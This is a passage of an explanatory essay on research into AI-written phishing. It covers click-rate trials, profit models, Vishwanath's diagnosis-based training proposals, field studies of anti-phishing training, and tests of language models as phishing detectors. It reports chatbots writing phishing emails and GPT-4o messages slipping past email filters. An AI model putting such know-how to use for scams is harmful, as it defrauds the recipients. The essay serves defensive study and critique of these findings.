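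The university told the Braunschweig staff about the phishing exercise and sent them training material a week before it began. The researchers therefore regard the click rates as a lower limit. This is plausible, since information alone reduced clicks by 7 percentage points in the Dutch ministry trial by Baillon and colleagues. However, the university also let the emails through its spam filter, which a criminal could not count on.

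These click rates greatly change the profit model's results. At the middle conversion rate and the US wage, automated phishing would lose about $18 an hour, and handwritten phishing at seven minutes per email would lose about $28. At the global wage, automated phishing would make about $14 an hour and handwritten phishing about $4. Automation still does better, but its advantage at the global wage shrinks from about $97 an hour to about $10.

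Heiding has since worked with the news agency Reuters to test phishing emails by newer chatbots on older people. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that about 11 percent of 108 senior volunteers clicked on emails from a set of nine written by five chatbots. Two emails by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude drew clicks, while those by ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. The total of about 12 clicks is far too small to rank the chatbots.

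In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write emails to 180 American workers, using between one and four levels of detail about their jobs. They then asked the workers, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, for their opinions. With each added level, the odds that workers said they intended to click rose by 28 percent. Such answers cannot predict what people do in a busy inbox, but the workers' reasons help explain the uneven results in the field. Details that matched their work made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones marked it as phishing.

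## His forecast for phishing and his proposals for defence

Heiding, Vishwanath and their colleagues predicted in Harvard Business Review in May 2024 that phishing would "increase drastically in quality and quantity over the coming years". Attackers had previously had to choose between sending one generic message to huge numbers of people, which cost little but seldom worked, and researching each target to write a personal email, which worked well but took too long to do for thousands of people. The article divides phishing into five stages: finding targets, gathering information about them, writing the emails, sending them, and using the results to improve the next round. Language models can help with all five, and the researchers estimated that this cuts costs by more than 95 percent. Once a personal email costs about as much as a generic one, attackers have little reason to send generic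 ones, so both the quality and the quantity of phishing increase.

They also argue that AI helps attackers more than defenders in phishing. They expect both sides to benefit in work such as spotting malicious network traffic, because defenders can improve their software too. But phishing targets people, and the human brain "cannot be patched or updated as easily".

For the forecast to come true, AI only has to do better than the mass mail it replaces, even if it writes less well than an expert. It did better in both the group's 2024 trial and the much larger one at Braunschweig. The argument about attackers and defenders is weaker because it assumes the recipient has to stop the attack. A filter that removes an email protects even a careless reader, and engineers can update the filter.

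Vishwanath has said little about AI outside his co-authored work. He mentioned it once in his August 2023 interview with Barclay Damon, saying that he was comparing an AI-based attack with one built on the V-Triad. In the same interview he said that attacks had grown in number but not in quality. He argued that criminals still used the methods that had worked on AOL's users in the 1990s, and did not need better ones while nobody dealt with the reasons people fall for them. This doesn't contradict the forecast, since attackers who would not pay for better emails may still use them when they cost almost nothing. But if crude emails already work well enough, better ones may add less to criminals' income than the article implies.

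### Evidence from real attacks

Records of real attacks are a poor test of the forecast, because most of them count incidents without showing who or what wrote the emails. In their 2026 journal paper, Heiding and colleagues cite FBI reports as evidence that phishing incidents rose by over 200 percent between 2019 and 2023. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, so phishing was already growing quickly before language models could have had much to do with it.

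More recently, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Organised crime operating like a tech startup*, reports on EvilTokens, a criminal service that supplies others with the means to run phishing attacks. Its AI-enabled attacks reportedly rose by 1,380 percent in 2026, and AI allowed it to personalise them as well as send more. The forecast predicts this, but the percentage means little without the starting number, since a rise from 10 attacks to 148 would also be 1,380 percent. One service can also grow by taking customers from another, without phishing increasing overall.

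Some of the most expensive frauds also depend on information that can't be found by searching the web. In an interview with Columbia Magazine, the security researcher Asaf Cidon describes emails that appear to come from a chief executive and tell the finance chief to pay a supplier at once. The criminals often break into the company's network first to study its finances, its current deals and who reports to whom. Breaking in adds to the cost of an attack, and cheaper writing lowers only part of the total.

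### Diagnosing users before training them

Vishwanath's own proposals for defence focus on the user, whether a person or an AI wrote the email. He compares employers to a doctor who gives every patient the same pill without an examination, then blames the patients when they stay ill. In his interview with KBKast, he complained that nobody has defined what it means to be "security aware" or set a standard for making phishing tests. Some people fail every test, and a record of clicks cannot show why. Companies that sell training profit when a failed test leads to more of it.

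His alternative is the cyber risk survey, which Cedarbaum describes in his review of *The Weakest Link*. Before a test, the employer shows the email to the IT staff who wrote it, or to a few users who will not take part. They rate from 0 to 10 how suspicious an average user would be of it and explain their rating in full sentences. Their answers give a baseline for how hard the email is to detect. After the test, the users who were tested answer two similar questions, and an analyst sorts their explanations by the parts of SCAM, such as mistaken beliefs or habit.

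Dana, the hospital employee in the earlier invented case, might write that she opened the payslip on her phone without thinking, or that she trusted it because it was a PDF. Telling her that PDFs can carry malicious code could correct the second mistake but would not help with the first.

Each user gets a risk score from 0 to 100 and the reasons for it, much like a credit report. Vishwanath told Barclay Damon that employers could run the survey once or twice a year and send fewer tests than they do now. The remedy depends on the reasons for the score. At some companies, he gave people with poor email habits iPads for reading their mail, so that a careless click could do less damage. He prefers guidance, according to Cedarbaum, but would restrict some users' access to certain systems if necessary.

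Vishwanath says that about 10 percent of people fall for every test and that his approach can cut this to less than 1 percent, but he gave no data for this in the interview. Hydari and colleagues found in university logs that most people who click once do not click the next time, even without a remedy. A useless remedy would therefore seem to work on people chosen because they had clicked once. A fair trial would diagnose a large group of users, randomly give half of them the remedy that fits their diagnosis and the other half ordinary training, and compare their clicks several months later.

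The survey also depends on people knowing why they clicked and being willing to say so. Someone who acted out of habit may invent a reason afterwards, and an employee who could lose access to a system has an incentive to give a flattering one. Cedarbaum writes that Vishwanath expects scepticism about such a short questionnaire but maintains that it has worked in practice.

### The hygiene analogy and the Cyber Hygiene Inventory

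In his chapter *Stop Telling People to Take Those Cyber Hygiene Multivitamins*, Vishwanath rejects the analogy between computer security and personal hygiene. Security experts often use it when they tell people to practise good cyber hygiene. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, he argued that the human body has evolved its own defences, whereas a computer has only those that people give it, and that failures in one part of a computer system can spread to others. He also argued that the analogy encourages people to trust a precaution blindly, and noted on one slide that food workers who wear gloves wash their hands only 27 percent as often as they should.

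The same thing can happen with website certificates, which encrypt the connection to a site. Experts used to tell people to look for one before trusting a site, but Cedarbaum notes that most phishing sites now have them. Someone who has learned to look for the certificate may therefore feel safe on a phishing site.

Vishwanath (2019) miscalculates the chance of a breach in his talk *Instilling Cyber Hygiene Among Users and Creating a Culture of Cyber Safety*. He imagines an attack that succeeds only if four things happen, each with a 10 percent chance: a certificate check fails, the email is relevant, it gets through the network and the user opens it. He puts the chance of a breach at 34 percent, but that is the chance that at least one of the four happens. The chance that all four happen is one in 10,000 if they are independent. His formula is correct for another of his examples, in which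 someone uses one password in five places and a thief needs to get it from only one of them.

Vishwanath proposes replacing the loose idea of hygiene with a measure of what people know and do. His Cyber Hygiene Inventory covers devices, passwords and logins, social media, email, and the security of connections. Users report, for instance, whether they know how to turn on two-factor authentication or check that their software is up to date. In the version from the talk, they rate their awareness, knowledge, technical capacity and likely behaviour from 0 to 5 on each of 20 questions. The maximum score is 100, and Vishwanath suggests aiming for 80 to 85. The separate ratings can show an employer what is missing. For example, an employee who knows how to use two-factor authentication but works on a system that doesn't offer it doesn't need a course. Vishwanath would also rank precautions by how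 much they improve security and how hard they are to follow, and start with the easy, important ones.

In *Cyber hygiene*, Vishwanath, Neo and colleagues (2020) developed an 18-question version of the inventory with the help of experts and a convenience sample of internet users. The version in the book has 25 questions. In the 2020 study, scores predicted people's beliefs about their own technical ability, how they processed information online and how they banked online. These results suggest that the inventory measures something real, but they don't show that people with high scores resist phishing better. Vishwanath in particular also has reason to doubt self-rated knowledge as a measure, since most people got his own question about PDFs wrong.

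### What field studies of training have found

His criticism of standard training has stronger support. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly phishing tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023. The hospital system had randomly assigned them to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked on a test email saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either a text or an interactive exercise and gave either general advice or advice about that email.

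Employees in the training groups failed the tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. Training made almost no difference to how many employees clicked on the vacation email, with 31 percent of the control group and between 30 and 32 percent of each training group doing so. The hospital's compulsory annual course did not seem to help either, as employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

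More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of failing later tests than those who received one but did not finish it. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, because people who finished the text pages did no better than people who did not. But employees had to answer every question to finish the exercise and only had to press a button at the end to finish the text, so those who finished the exercise may simply have been more careful.

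In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. They randomly assigned people to video lectures with a quiz, to the same lectures followed by interactive exercises, or to no training until after the study. Within three months, each person received one simulated phishing email. Neither kind of training significantly changed how many people clicked or how many reported the email. The untrained group was small because the firm needed most of its staff to complete their yearly training, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

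Rozema and Davis also rated the emails on NIST's Phish Scale, and the click rate rose from 7 percent for easy emails to 15 percent for hard ones. This supports Vishwanath's case for grading test emails, although they tested NIST's scale and not his V-Triad.

Some training may even do harm. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees of a large organisation for 15 months. Of those who saw a voluntary training page after clicking, 801 clicked on two or more simulated emails, compared with 647 of those who saw no training. In a later study, which Ho and colleagues summarise, Lain's team found that training helped slightly, but no more than emails that only warned people of the consequences of failing again. That result fits SCAM, because a warning can make people more suspicious without teaching them anything about phishing.

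Vishwanath overstates the case, however. He told KBKast that every academic study had shown that awareness training doesn't work, or that any effect is very short-lived. According to Ho and colleagues, most earlier research found that training after a click helped people recognise phishing, though many of those studies took place in laboratories or had no proper control group. The practice attack in the Dutch ministry trial also had a lasting effect. Vishwanath's claim that any effect is short-lived has better support. In several studies that Ho and colleagues review, people's gains on security quizzes had vanished after four or five months, and in one after a month.

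None of these trials tested Vishwanath's alternative, which is to tailor training to the reason an employee was fooled. UC San Diego Health tailored some of its training to the email that had fooled the employee. Two people who clicked on the vacation email, one out of habit and one because the sender looked genuine, would have received the same page.

Other studies come closer. Hydari and colleagues describe a study in which Jensen and colleagues gave some of 355 students and university staff mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and pay attention, and gave others more rules for spotting phishing. The mindfulness group was less susceptible than both the rules group and an untrained group. This supports Vishwanath's view that people need to change how they read as well as what they know, but everyone in the mindfulness group received the same training, without a diagnosis. Abbasi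 and colleagues did tailor their help. They built a model that predicts each employee's susceptibility to phishing websites, and spent three months testing warnings based on those predictions with 1,218 employees. Their model is different from Vishwanath's SCAM, though, and website warnings are a narrower remedy than the ones he proposes.

The San Diego results also complicate his idea of the weak link. In a typical month about 10 percent of employees clicked, which matches the share he says always fall for tests. But the people who clicked changed from month to month. By the end of the eight months, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once, and only 3.5 percent had failed four or more tests. Some people are more vulnerable than others, as the university logs also show, but an employer that protected only its repeat clickers would leave out most of the people who eventually click.

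Under the checklist in the 2024 article, a company can reach the highest level of preparedness without finding out why its employees click, the step Vishwanath considers most important. Heiding and colleagues describe four levels. At the highest, a company trains its staff every month, more than 85 percent of them are satisfied with the training, and the manager in charge has at least five years' experience. The company also has a simple way to report suspected phishing and a well-rehearsed plan for responding to attacks. But employees can be satisfied with training that has no effect on them. Vishwanath told Barclay Damon that companies can add his diagnosis to the training they already have, so the two positions are not strictly incompatible. By 2026 the group had become less hopeful about training. In their journal paper, Heiding and colleagues cite both Ho and Rozema and call training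 unlikely to offer enough protection, especially against AI-enhanced attacks, though they think language models could improve it by adapting it to each user.

### Language models as phishing detectors

In 2023, Heiding and colleagues also tested whether language models can recognise phishing. They gave 20 phishing emails and four legitimate ones from their own inboxes to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM and LLaMA. Claude sometimes did better than people, while other models missed obvious phishing. When the researchers repeated a question about the same email, the model's estimate of the chance that it was malicious could vary between 40 and 80 percent. Asking whether anything about an email was suspicious, rather than what its purpose was, more than doubled the chance of a correct detection. The researchers point out that people react in much the same way.

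In the 2024 test, Heiding and colleagues had two models score 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones for suspicion, and counted any score above 50 percent as an alarm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25 percent of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails, going by its results for each type of email, and flagged two legitimate ones. In a smaller comparison of five models, asking directly about suspicion again improved detection, but it made Mistral raise many false alarms.

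Claude's 97.25 percent detection rate depends heavily on which emails the researchers chose. AI models wrote 301 of the 363, and Claude caught all of these, as well as all nine written by human experts. The other 53 were everyday phishing emails, and Claude missed ten of them, a detection rate of 81 percent. That figure may be the better guide for an ordinary inbox. Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, so phishing emails sent from a hijacked account at a real company might be harder to catch.

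Claude did not wrongly flag any legitimate emails, but it was tested on only 18. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 percent of legitimate emails would still get through 18 of them without a mistake about one time in twenty, so the test cannot rule out a false-alarm rate that high. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, of which 1 percent are phishing. The filter would catch about 97 of the 100 phishing emails, but at a false-alarm rate of 15 percent it would also flag 1,485 legitimate ones. Only about one alarm in sixteen would be real, and employees would soon learn to ignore them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the filter would flag only about ten legitimate emails alongside the 97 phishing ones. To show that a filter is that accurate, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 legitimate emails without an error.

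Heiding and colleagues cite a later study by Opara and colleagues (2025), in which phishing messages written by GPT-4o got past the filters of major email providers. A method that analyses writing style detected the messages with 96 percent accuracy, but such a method becomes less useful as more people write ordinary email with AI, because it detects how a message was written rather than what the sender wants. Today's models are much stronger than those in either of the Heiding group's tests and probably judge emails better, though attackers can use them too.

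The attacker's cost advantage is smaller than the 2024 article suggests. Heiding and colleagues report that screening 1,000 emails with a language model cost between $3 and $9, and they conclude that most models would already prevent more losses than they cost to run. But a defender has to screen all the mail. If 1 percent of it is phishing, screening costs between 30 and 90 cents for each phishing email, while the attacker spends about five cents to send one. In the group's profit model, recipients lose an average of $1.72 per automated email, so screening is worth the money. At the click rate in the Braunschweig trial, the average loss would be about 32 cents, and only the cheapest screening would pay for itself.
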